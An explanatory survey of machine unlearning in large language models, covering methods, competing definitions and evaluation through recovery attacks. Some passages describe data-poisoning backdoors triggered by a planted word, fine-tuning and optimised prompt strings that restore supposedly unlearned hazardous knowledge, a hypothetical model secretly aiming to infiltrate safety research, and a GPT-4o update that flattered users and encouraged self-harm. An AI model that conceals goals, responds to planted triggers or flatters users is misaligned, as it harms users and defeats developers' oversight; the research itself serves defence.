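# Open problems in unlearning for large language models: objectives, evaluation and the theory of forgetting

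## What machine unlearning is and how it is done in language models

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data, or of chosen knowledge, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The idea is older than today's large language models, the text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but these models have made it more urgent. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers published since 2021. Demand for unlearning comes from people who want their personal details removed from a model, copyright holders who object to the use of their books, and developers who do not want their model to help someone make a weapon. There are many methods, and they require far less computation than retraining, but researchers disagree about what they achieve.

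### Why a model has no record to delete

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It consists of a fixed series of calculations, arranged in layers, and the numbers those calculations use, called weights. A large model has billions of weights. At each position in a text, the model turns the preceding words into an internal representation, which is a long list of numbers (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, *Forget What Comes Next*, 2026). A last step turns that list into a probability for every possible next token.

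Training sets a model's weights. The training program takes a stretch of text and computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a poor prediction means a high loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. It moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next stretch of text. A large model is trained on trillions of tokens in this way.

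Training on a sentence about somebody's birthplace therefore shifts a great many of the model's weights slightly, and other sentences shift the same weights before and after it. An administrator can delete a row from a database, but the model has no equivalent row to delete, and deleting the original document from the company's servers doesn't change the weights. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that once a model has memorised personal data, its developer or even another user may be able to reconstruct that data from the model, whether or not it is still in the database.

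### From deletion requests to hazardous knowledge

The term "machine unlearning" comes from Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, which started from ordinary deletion requests. For example, by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results under a "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's highest court. Cao and Yang pointed out that a system that erases raw data still keeps everything it has computed from that data, including any model trained on it.

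Some simple models can forget a training sample without being retrained. One test case was Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that works from counts, such as how many malicious training samples contain a given feature. To forget a sample, the program subtracts it from every count it contributed to and recomputes the probabilities. This took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. For counting models of this kind, the result is identical to the retrained model.

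This approach fails for models trained step by step. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so removing one sample may change every later step. Cao and Yang proposed resuming training from the final weights without the sample, which reproduces retraining if the algorithm can end at only one set of weights. Training a large neural network can end at very many, so resuming it offers no such assurance. Their definition of complete unlearning has lasted better than their method. They called unlearning complete when the resulting system gives the same predictions as one retrained from scratch, and measured completeness as the share of test inputs on which the two agree.

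Later researchers extended unlearning to targets that no single record contains. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels, as a test case for copyright. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove hazardous knowledge. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, chosen to be close to dangerous information without containing it, and tried to lower a model's score on them. Their own method reduced the accuracy of the open model Zephyr-7B on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where random guessing gives 25%. The model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it did much worse on introductory virology.

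A capability is harder to specify as a target for unlearning than a set of documents. A person who asks for erasure can, at least in principle, identify the documents. Nobody can list every sentence from which a model learned virology, so Li and colleagues used a collection of relevant biology papers as a proxy for the topic. Barez and colleagues regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because privacy requests concern identifiable data points, whereas a capability has no such clear boundary.

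### The terms and the usual objective

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence should be removed or, as in the virology case, text that represents a topic. The retain set is the data whose influence should stay. A reference model, equivalent to Cao and Yang's retrained system, is trained without the forget set and serves as the standard of comparison. Large commercial models usually have no reference model because, as Qiu and colleagues observe, retraining at that scale is generally infeasible, and outside auditors have no access to the training data.

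Removal eliminates the information, or its influence, from the weights, whereas suppression stops the model from expressing information that its weights may still hold. A model may decline to answer in either case, so Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a refusal alone does not establish removal.

Most methods start from the trained model and fine-tune it, which means giving it a further, much shorter round of training. They differ in what this round tries to minimise, but the general form is nearly always the same:

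L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The forget loss, L_forget, is low when the model does badly, or at least differently, on the forget set. The retain loss, L_retain, is low when the model still does well on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Xu and colleagues add an optional third term that penalises moving far from the original weights. Because the same weights serve both sets, training on the forget loss alone can damage the model's other knowledge. Even with a retain loss, knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover may not be protected.

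### One forgotten author

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a test bed of invented people that makes the differences between unlearning methods visible. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, each as 20 questions and answers about details such as birthplace, parents' occupations, books and prizes. They then fine-tuned existing models on all 200. Llama-2-7B learned the biographies almost by heart, with the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rising from 0.36 to 0.98 out of 1. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the others. Because the authors are fictitious, the model could have learned about them only from these biographies. The reference model also takes little compute to produce, because it needs only the same brief fine-tuning with the chosen authors left out.

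Suppose the model must forget one of the authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who was born in Kuwait City, and someone asks it for the city and country of his birth.

The reference model was not trained on Al-Kuwaiti's biography, but it would probably still answer a question about him. Fine-tuning on the other authors has taught it to answer such questions in a confident full sentence, so it guesses. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, shows this with a reference model that received two questions at once. It invented a wrong answer about the forgotten author, born in Astana, and correctly named the retained one, born in Accra. In Al-Kuwaiti's case, a model could guess "Kuwait City" from his surname alone, because Maini and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to choose names that fit the place of birth. Similarly, in *TULIP* (2026), the reference model answers "Hiroshi Saito" when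 asked to name an author born in Tokyo. A correct answer about a forgotten author is thus weak evidence that the model retains information about him, unless one also knows how the reference model would have answered.

### What each family of methods does to the answer

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest approach in language models. Each update raises the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it, so "Kuwait City" becomes less and less probable after the question. The problem is that the loss has no upper limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model comes closer to the reference model for a short while and then collapses into gibberish, and that the right moment to stop followed no pattern they could discern. Adding a retain loss helps, but not always enough. When Maini and colleagues asked one model treated this way about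 a forgotten author's future plans, its reply ended with "running running running". Gibberish can also still reveal the forgotten information. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) gives an example from Dream-7B, a model that fills in blanks across the whole answer instead of writing from left to right. Asked for an author's name and birthplace after gradient ascent, the model produced a jumble of words that included the author's full name and "Bangladesh", the country of his birth.

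Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to repair gradient ascent. NPO changes the model in the same direction, but scales each update by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the forgotten answer becomes less probable than it was under the starting model. (Zhang and colleagues call the starting model the "reference model", which is a different use of the term.) With a retain loss added, the treated model wrote fluent sentences with the wrong facts, so it might place Al-Kuwaiti's birth in another city. The retain loss protected the other authors, and raising its weight from 0 to 2 also made the treated model resemble the retrained one more closely on the forgotten authors, perhaps because the treated model kept the usual sentence patterns and lost only the facts. At a weight of 5 the resemblance declined again.

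Other experiments with NPO had worse results. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) asked a small model, Phi-1.5, the question about Al-Kuwaiti after NPO, and it replied that he was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait, word for word as in the biography. The paper counts this as a failure. That may be right, since NPO answers often repeated the original text nearly verbatim, but this question is weak evidence because a model could guess Kuwait from the surname. In the diffusion-model experiment, the model produced part of the forgotten author's name after NPO, followed by "works works works works". The same loss can evidently lead to a fluent falsehood, the original fact or repeated words, depending on the model and the settings.

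Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from the work on hazardous knowledge, targets the model's internal representations, also called activations, rather than its output probabilities. RMU draws a random direction before fine-tuning starts. The forget loss then pulls the activations at one chosen layer towards that direction whenever the input comes from the forget set. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the retain loss, which keeps the activations on retained text close to those of the original model. Li and colleagues describe a closely related method, CUT, which replaces the random direction with the difference between the activations for a prompt that casts the model as a novice in a subject and those for a prompt that casts it as an expert. CUT changes the weights of only three neighbouring layers.

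If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same signal for every token of a forgotten biography. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate this with a forgotten author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. Because the signal is identical for both parents, the model has to give them the same occupation or none. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) reaches a matching conclusion by analysis, finding that the choice of the next word becomes close to random once the activations no longer depend on the preceding words. Such a model should produce noise when asked about Al-Kuwaiti. Real models fall short of this. In an example from *TULIP*, Llama-3.1-8B after RMU correctly names a forgotten author from Cape Town before becoming incoherent. Shkabrii and colleagues propose a less drastic alternative, PINT, which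 requires only that the activations carry no information about the next token. A model treated with PINT can still give the two parents different, false occupations.

Another family of methods trains the model to give a different answer. Maini and colleagues paired each question about a forgotten author with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" and fine-tuned on those pairs together with the retain set. This is ordinary training, with no step that raises the loss. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* records a model tuned in this way replying "I'm not sure" to a question about Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), most of the refusal-tuned models also gave stock refusals to questions about retained authors. The replies can also be false. In *R-TOFU* (2025), which extends the test to models that write out their reasoning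 before they answer, one model replies that the information was not in its training data, although it was.

The new answer can be a substitute fact instead of a refusal. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes how Eldan and Russinovich did this with Harry Potter. They trained a copy of the model further on the novels and compared its predictions with the original's to find the words most closely tied to the books. They then replaced these words with generic ones and fine-tuned the original model on the resulting text. The same method would teach the model to give a different birthplace for Al-Kuwaiti, and its answer would look much like the reference model's guess.

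Weight subtraction needs no forget loss. Lizzo and Heck describe the basic method, known as task vectors. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, and then subtracts that difference, usually scaled, from the original model. To forget Al-Kuwaiti, the copy would receive extra training on his biography alone. The hope is that reversing the weight changes that helped the copy learn the biography better will make the original model forget it. A small subtraction would probably leave the answer "Kuwait City" in place, a large one would damage the model's command of language, and one somewhere in between would produce a false or vague answer. Whether that middle range is wide enough to be useful depends on how much the biography shares with everything else the model has learned.

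The last family of methods leaves the model's weights unchanged. An instruction placed before every question can tell the model to treat Al-Kuwaiti as unknown, or a filter can catch questions about him and return a fixed refusal. A more elaborate version, which Lizzo and Heck also describe, trains a second model to remember the forget set and subtracts its scores for each possible next word from the main model's scores. The visible answer, such as "I'm not sure" or another city, may be as good as with any other method. But these methods only suppress the information, so anyone who runs the model without them still gets Kuwait City. Maini and colleagues conclude that instructions in the prompt provide no real privacy in the sense of the right to be forgotten. This objection is weaker for a company that never releases its weights and controls every question that reaches the model.

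### Three disputes

Researchers disagree about the goal of unlearning. Some want the model to answer as the reference model would, even if that means guessing Kuwait City. Others ask only that it stop revealing the fact, or that nobody be able to restore the fact with a little further training. Some hold that a model can lose data cleanly only if its developers prepared for this while training it. Researchers also disagree about what happens when an update makes "Kuwait City" improbable. The update may have erased the association between the man and the city, or it may have left the association intact and kept it from affecting the output, and the model's answers may not show which happened. Researchers therefore also dispute which test, on the answers or on the weights, could show that the fact is gone, and whether any test can.

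## The view that unlearning means matching a model retrained without the data

Some researchers still firmly defend Cao and Yang's original standard. Yoon, Jun and No argue in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) that the word "unlearning" should be reserved for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set, a goal other researchers call retrain equivalence. Much of the work now called unlearning, including the removal of hazardous knowledge, would then need a different name.

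### A standard that needs no content policy

Yoon and colleagues start from a training set D and a forget set F that specifies exactly which examples must go. Training involves chance, because the initial weights and the order of the examples vary, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Let Θ′ be the model after unlearning and Θ_R the reference model, trained on D without F. Unlearning is exact if the two have the same distribution, and approximate if

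Dist(P(Θ′), P(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

where P(·) is the distribution of a model, Dist is a measure of distance and τ is the tolerance. The distance may concern the weights or only the model's behaviour. Yoon and colleagues leave that choice open and insist only on the baseline. (Whether any method can reach it is a separate matter, on which *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) is pessimistic.)

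Without such a baseline, somebody has to decide what the model may say. A developer who wants a model to forget how to make bombs must decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. A model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France might or might not be allowed to say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. "Forget Stephen King" could refer to his life, his novels or the films based on them. Two companies could answer these questions differently without either being wrong. A forget set settles them without anyone's judgement, because the model may say whatever it would have said about King if it had never been trained on those documents.

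By this standard, hardly any of the usual methods aim at unlearning. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, RMU as obfuscation, the Harry Potter experiment as editing, and training on "I don't know" answers as refusal. Each method trains the model towards a target its designer chose, such as a low probability for one sentence or a stock reply, and a model retrained without the data might not meet that target.

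But someone still has to choose F. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) consider what data to delete so that an image model forgets Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted images would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than anyone intended. Yoon and colleagues can reply that such a request is not a request for unlearning. That reply is consistent, but it limits the standard to cases where someone can identify the records, such as a person's data, a dataset used without a licence or a batch of corrupted examples.

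### What the retrained model may still know

Even then, the retrained model may know the very fact that somebody wanted gone. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain this with a measure of memorisation that compares two sets of training runs:

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x, trained with x] − Pr[correct on x, trained without x]

An unusual example, such as a photograph of a cat labeled "chair", has a high score because no model would predict that label without training on that example. A fact that hundreds of other documents repeat has a score near zero. If the forget set contains only such widely repeated facts, the correct way to achieve retrain equivalence is to leave the model unchanged.

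Matching a retrained model will not satisfy someone who wanted a chatbot to stop repeating their address. Bogen and colleagues add that a retrained model might produce a phone number that was not in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. If a user supplies some details about a person, the model might also infer that person's health from what it learned about similar people. Yoon and colleagues answer that unlearning is meant to remove the influence of specified data, not to guarantee that the model withholds the information. If the same information is in material the developer may lawfully use, a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it, and blocking it anyway is a policy choice by the company.

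This argument successfully defends the definition. It also shows that erasing knowledge the retained documents also contain is a mistake, even though a test that only checks whether the model withholds the information would reward it. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this mistake. But the argument doesn't help the person whose address the model can still reveal, so retrain equivalence can be the right definition of deletion without being the right remedy for exposure.

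### Derived capabilities

The best argument for the standard concerns influence that extends beyond the forgotten examples. Yoon and colleagues call an ability a "derived capability" if it plausibly came from the forget set and applies to cases outside it.

Suppose a company trains its model on worked mathematical solutions written by a rival's model, although the rival's terms forbid this, and the company's model becomes better at mathematics in general. The rival then demands that the company remove the data. The company could train its model to refuse every question in the dataset, and the removal would look completely successful on a test made of those questions. But the model would still use the skill it gained from the solutions to solve new problems.

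Under retrain equivalence, unlearning must remove the skill to the extent that a retrained model would lack it. If the model solves 60% of a set of new problems and a retrained one would solve 45%, unlearning should bring it down to about 45%. Staying at 60% would be a failure, and so would falling to 20%. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this is often uncomfortable, since the data people want removed is frequently entangled with abilities they want to keep. They still hold that a method designed to preserve a skill that came from the forget set may be useful but isn't unlearning. That conclusion is hard to avoid, because a company that deletes the solutions but keeps the skill still has most of what made the solutions worth taking.

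The mathematics case is hypothetical, but researchers have tested their other case, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned about 1.5% of the training data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on film reviews. In one attack, a trigger word in a review made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer instead of judging the review. They then ran eight unlearning methods with every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the original training compute. No method matched retraining across the attacks.

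When the poison lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy, further training on the clean data repaired most of the damage. With the most poison, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with about 89% after retraining. Further training generally failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. In another experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues added random noise to some training inputs, kept a copy of the noise, and later checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with it. They found a correlation after every unlearning method, although most of the methods had done well on a standard membership test, which guesses from the model's loss whether it trained on an example.

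Poisoning also exposes a weakness of the standard. Pawelczyk and colleagues knew every poisoned example because they had planted them, but a real victim usually finds only some. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining without only those examples fails, because the new model learns the same behaviour from the ones that remain. An unlearned model could match the retrained model perfectly and still respond to the attacker's trigger.

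### Testing against a reference

Yoon and colleagues want anyone who claims unlearning to name a reference model, say how they obtained it, and report how far the unlearned model is from it on the forget set and in general usefulness. The researchers also ask for recovery tests and for held-out tasks that test derived capabilities, such as unfamiliar mathematics problems in the case above. Recovery tests check whether a little further training or compression of the weights brings the forgotten material back more readily than it would in the reference model.

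Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, show what measuring the distance can reveal. They draw 100 answers to each question from the retrained model, with probabilities p_r, and 100 from the unlearned model, with probabilities p_u, and compute how unlikely each model finds the other's answers:

FADE = E_r[log p_r(x) − log p_u(x)] + E_u[log p_u(x) − log p_r(x)]

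E_r and E_u are averages over the answers x from the retrained and the unlearned model. A score of zero means that the two models answer alike. Two models retrained with different random seeds never score exactly zero, so Cho and colleagues used the score between such models as the realistic goal. None of the five methods they tried on TOFU's fictitious authors reached it, and gradient ascent moved further from it as unlearning went on.

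One question is about the profession of an author's father. Three models retrained without the biography assigned probabilities of roughly 15%, 41% and 18% to the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei". A model trained to prefer refusals assigned that answer a probability of about one in a billion. It replied instead that its understanding didn't cover the subject, a response that a retrained model would practically never produce.

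Another common objection to the standard is that it means copying a model that makes things up, as the dermatologist example shows. Yoon and colleagues reply that a model without the evidence will naturally guess, and that deletion never guaranteed accuracy. Guessing also has an advantage, because a conspicuous refusal shows that there was something to delete. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found a similar giveaway in image classifiers. Methods that only lower the probability of a forgotten class fail to spread that probability over similar classes as a retrained model would, and an attacker can detect the difference. A real person might still object to an invented profession as much as to the true one. The standard doesn't address this objection, and a developer who prefers a refusal has to defend it as policy.

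The harder objection is the amount of compute that retraining takes. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) observes that most studies have no retrained model to compare against and so rely on indirect measures. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a typical one, which requires the model's average error on held-out examples to stay close to its level before unlearning. But the original model was trained on the forget set, so this rule can require a developer to preserve a skill that a model retrained without that data would lack.

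In their conference slides, Yoon and colleagues answer that "hard to measure is no license to blur the term". As a point about words, that is right: the cost of checking a claim doesn't change what the claim means. They also allow proxies for the reference, provided the researcher states what each one fails to capture, and here the difficulty comes back. The proxies they suggest are of very unequal quality:

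- A developer can repeat only the fine-tuning stage without the forget set. If the data entered at that stage, this is close to the real thing. It's no help with data from the original training.
- A saved copy of the model from before it saw the forget set has also missed everything else it learned afterwards. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models two sets of made-up facts together and then had to forget one set. On the facts to be kept, the earlier copy had a loss of 6.6, against 2.4 for a properly retrained model.
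- A smaller model is cheap to retrain, but a large model may draw skills from the same data that a small one doesn't.

Proxies for retraining are weakest when a large model has learned a general skill from documents scattered through its original training data. The retraining standard is attractive because it accounts for this kind of influence. Researchers could test how much this weakness matters by fully retraining small models without the data and checking how often each proxy gives the same result as a comparison with the retrained model.

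Yang and Yeung's experiments covered nine small models in 45 runs, each with its own retrained reference. Treated models that looked close to the reference on the wordings used in training still retained the supposedly forgotten facts when tested with other wordings. Their loss on paraphrases was 2.82 nats (units of natural logarithm) lower than for facts they had never learned. How well a distance to the reference measures forgetting therefore depends on the questions used to compute it. Retraining the reference again could shift the loss on a fact by close to one nat, so differences smaller than that mean little.

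They also retaught each treated model the forgotten facts and measured how much it then differed from the original on everything else. With a fixed pass mark, the retrained reference passed in only 7 of the 45 runs. Failing a mark that the reference itself usually fails can't show that unlearning went wrong, which supports Yoon and colleagues' insistence on comparing recovery test results with the reference's.

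There is less direct evidence on derived capabilities in language models. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) generated text to which a model assigns higher probability after brief training on the forget set, then altered it to look unlike the forget set. After unlearning with NPO or RMU, the usual measures gave conflicting results for the forget set and this related text in 61.1% of scenarios, mostly showing less forgetting on the related text. This is a good reason to distrust tests confined to the forget set. But Jia and colleagues had no retrained models for comparison, and a model never trained on a novel may still do well on fan fiction about it, so their result can't show how much of the remaining ability came from the forget set.

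### Who gets the word

Triantafillou and colleagues agree that the field uses one word for two problems, but they swap the names. They call retrain equivalence "untraining". They use "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept when the forget set contains only some examples of it. The reference is then a model trained on no such examples. Deleting two virology papers out of thousands would be untraining and would change little. Unlearning virology with those two papers as the forget set would mean matching a model trained on no virology. They therefore count removing hazardous knowledge as unlearning, whereas Yoon and colleagues call it capability suppression.

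One could also keep "unlearning" for everything and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would accept this if each qualifier came with its own guarantee and baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues are less willing, because "data unlearning" might describe either the procedure's input or its result, and the same forget set can lead to no change, the loss of one example's influence or the loss of an entire concept.

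Both camps judge unlearning by comparison with a retrained model, but they disagree about how much data to leave out of its training. Experiments can't settle which standard should be called "unlearning", and the name matters little if researchers state which data they left out. Leaving out every example of a concept would, at least in theory, deal with poisoned examples that nobody has discovered. But someone would then have to judge which examples belong to the concept, and the narrower standard was attractive because it required no such judgement. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that for some abilities there is no list of examples to leave out. So many different images teach a model to detect edges, for instance, that no natural subset of them could be removed.

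## The views that judge unlearning by outputs or by resistance to recovery

Retrain equivalence depends on where a model's knowledge came from, but many people who want unlearning care more about what somebody can get out of the model. Some would judge a method by the deployed system's outputs to users. Others, mostly concerned with dangerous knowledge, would judge it by whether someone who can alter the weights could recover the knowledge.

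### Non-disclosure as the goal

If a chatbot gives out a person's address, the harm begins when a user reads the answer. On the output view, the person has what they need once the chatbot reliably stops giving out the address, whether the company changed the model's weights or put a filter around them. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) make the clearest case for this view in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. They concede that guardrails, meaning instructions and filters around an unchanged model, can't meet a definition of unlearning that compares the model's weights with those of a retrained model. But they argue that changing the outputs can be enough when users reach the model only through an API, which takes in text and returns answers.

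One test of guardrails on the standard benchmarks used Eldan and Russinovich's 300 Harry Potter questions, each preceded by the same short instruction to ignore the books. GPT-4 graded the answers for familiarity with the novels. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction better, and GPT-4 showed less familiarity than any of the fine-tuned models, though it may have benefited from also being the grader. The instruction also cut Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing. Fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.7%.

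The instruction made no difference on TOFU's fictitious authors, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the answers instead. When there were 20 authors to forget, a simple search for their names blocked 92% of the answers about them and none of the correct answers about anyone else. GPT-4 did about as well when used as the filter. Llama-2-7B also blocked 92% of the answers about the 20 authors, but it let through only 21% of the others.

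If a search for names, which isn't unlearning in the ordinary sense, nearly solves a benchmark, then a good score there can't show that fine-tuning has done anything deeper. Guardrails are therefore a fair baseline even for researchers who reject the output view. *ICCU* (2026) still compares against two guardrails, in a harder setting where unlearning requests accumulate and the guardrail must honour all of them at once. The filters' stock refusals would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model, but Thaker and colleagues reply that a real user never has both models to compare.

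Their case assumes "honest but curious" users, who ask ordinary questions and don't try to trick the system. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*. They also define their goal by behaviour, as hard limits on what a system may do in any context, but the limits must hold against people trying to break them. Filters alone then look much weaker, because users can often override an instruction in the prompt, and the classifiers that screen questions and answers make mistakes. A guardrail can give a firm guarantee only in special cases, for example by tracking which sources a model has read and denying it access to a bank account if one of them is untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore want controls on the training data, the weights and the surrounding system together.

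The output view also suits some targets better than others. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* compares dangerous knowledge with toxic language in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A loss designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%. The second loss needs a direction dᵢ at each of several layers i, which a simple classifier finds by learning to recognise toxic text. If hᵢ is the model's activation at the last token of a toxic text, the loss is the average over such texts of

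Σᵢ (hᵢ · dᵢ)²

which is zero when the activations have no component along any of the directions.

Its results cast doubt on whether one objective, or one test, can serve both targets, though the paper doesn't argue that controlling outputs is enough for either. An insult causes harm when someone reads it, and a person who retrains a model to be abusive gains little they couldn't have written themselves, except perhaps volume. But a person who restores a model's knowledge of a pathogen may gain something they couldn't get any other way.

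### Resistance to recovery as the goal

Barez and colleagues set a stricter goal for safety work. The model must neither exhibit nor retain what the forget set demonstrates. A filter can keep the model from exhibiting it but doesn't change what the model retains. They want evidence that nobody can recover the knowledge, even under deliberate pressure, and that it doesn't resurface in long conversations or unfamiliar contexts.

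The main reason for such a demanding standard is that nobody can list every attack in advance. A model may withstand every known method of extracting a piece of information and fail against a new one, because its weights still contain the information. Removing the information from the weights would also protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

This explains why researchers retrain a model to test it even when its users will only ever chat with it. An attacker who can change the weights has more freedom than one who can only write prompts, so Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, treat the success of retraining as an upper limit on what other attacks can achieve. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, turn the idea into a score. They fine-tune the treated model on the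 forget set several times, with different step sizes, and keep the best result that any attempt reaches. In symbols, the score for a model θ is

max over a in A of S(a(θ))

where A is the set of attempts, a(θ) is the model after attempt a, and S measures its performance on the forgotten material. A good method keeps this low without damaging the abilities that should stay.

A member of the same team gives a further reason, which doesn't involve an outside attacker, in the personal essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. Suppose a model secretly aims to infiltrate safety research. It can do less damage if it doesn't know where researchers discuss their work or what their tests look like, and its developer can then argue that it is safe because it is unable to do harm. A filter on forbidden topics helps less here because the model could act on what it knows without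 stating it.

### What each level of access calls for

Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides specify what the person they are worried about can do to the model.

Non-disclosure is the right standard for people who have only chat access, because they can use the model's knowledge only through its answers. The company also keeps control of the system, so it can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a filter that fails. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recall that OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

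Still, non-disclosure has to hold against a system's actual users, and those of a public chatbot may not all be "honest but curious". Even honest users may get the information. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) finds that unlearning methods struggle to withhold it from people who ask only simple questions but vary the format. Thaker and colleagues noticed that innocent rewording of the WMDP questions can cause problems for guardrails too. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) asks anyone who unlearns through an API to state whether they claim suppression in deployment, robust access control, or actual removal. That would help researchers and organisations who, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, treat suppression and removal as interchangeable and so misjudge what unlearning can do for legal compliance.

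A fine-tuning service gives customers more power, because they can upload examples on which the company trains a private copy of the model. The company runs the copy on its own servers, where it can keep its filters in place, and it can inspect the examples. But Barez and colleagues report that small amounts of harmless, unrelated training data have brought back supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge, and a check for dangerous examples would let such data through. Customers may also disguise harmful examples, and Casper and colleagues describe reliably detecting this as an open problem. A sensible standard for such a service is that no training it allows should bring the knowledge back while the remaining filters are in place. This standard requires resistance to recovery only up to a known limit, because the company decides how much training it sells.

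Once anyone can download the weights, controlling outputs no longer works. Users can run the model without the filter, and the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Unlearning must then be judged by what someone with their own data and no supervision can do with the weights. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes one such attacker, who has the treated weights and a few of the forgotten examples but not the original model.

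If the original weights are already public, unlearning comes too late. Thaker and colleagues conclude that unlearning personal data makes sense only for models whose weights stay private, where only the outputs matter. They overlook the company that unlearns first and publishes the weights afterwards, and a filter would not help that company. A company that offers only chat today may also publish its weights later or have them stolen, so the appropriate standard can change after unlearning.

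A model that passes the stricter test, resistance to recovery, can still fail the test of outputs. Casper and colleagues cite a model whose developers had kept material on biological threats out of its training data, but which could still answer questions about them when someone supplied a relevant textbook or scientific paper. A system that searches the web can find such documents by itself, so its answers may contain knowledge that its weights don't. A developer who worries about both outputs and recovery therefore has to test for each.

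### Why resistance to recovery has no natural limit

Any model, including one that has never seen the material, will fail a recovery test that runs long enough, because someone with the weights and enough textbooks can teach a model virology, for example. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this difficult enough.

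Short tests can have a milder version of the same problem, because the test itself may supply some of the knowledge it is meant to detect. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, which is older than TOFU and so could not have been trained on facts about TOFU's fictitious authors. They turned these facts into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on questions it hadn't trained on rose significantly, which Feng and colleagues attribute to patterns that the questions share. If the model had been through unlearning first, a tester might have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

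They suspect that prompts can do the same. In one earlier attack on an unlearned model, a computer search produced a string of 100 tokens that raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55% when placed before each question. A string of that length, with about 32,000 possible tokens at each position, can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

and Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding the answers would take about 1,430 bits. So the string had room for them. But the search had used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to more than a thousand others.

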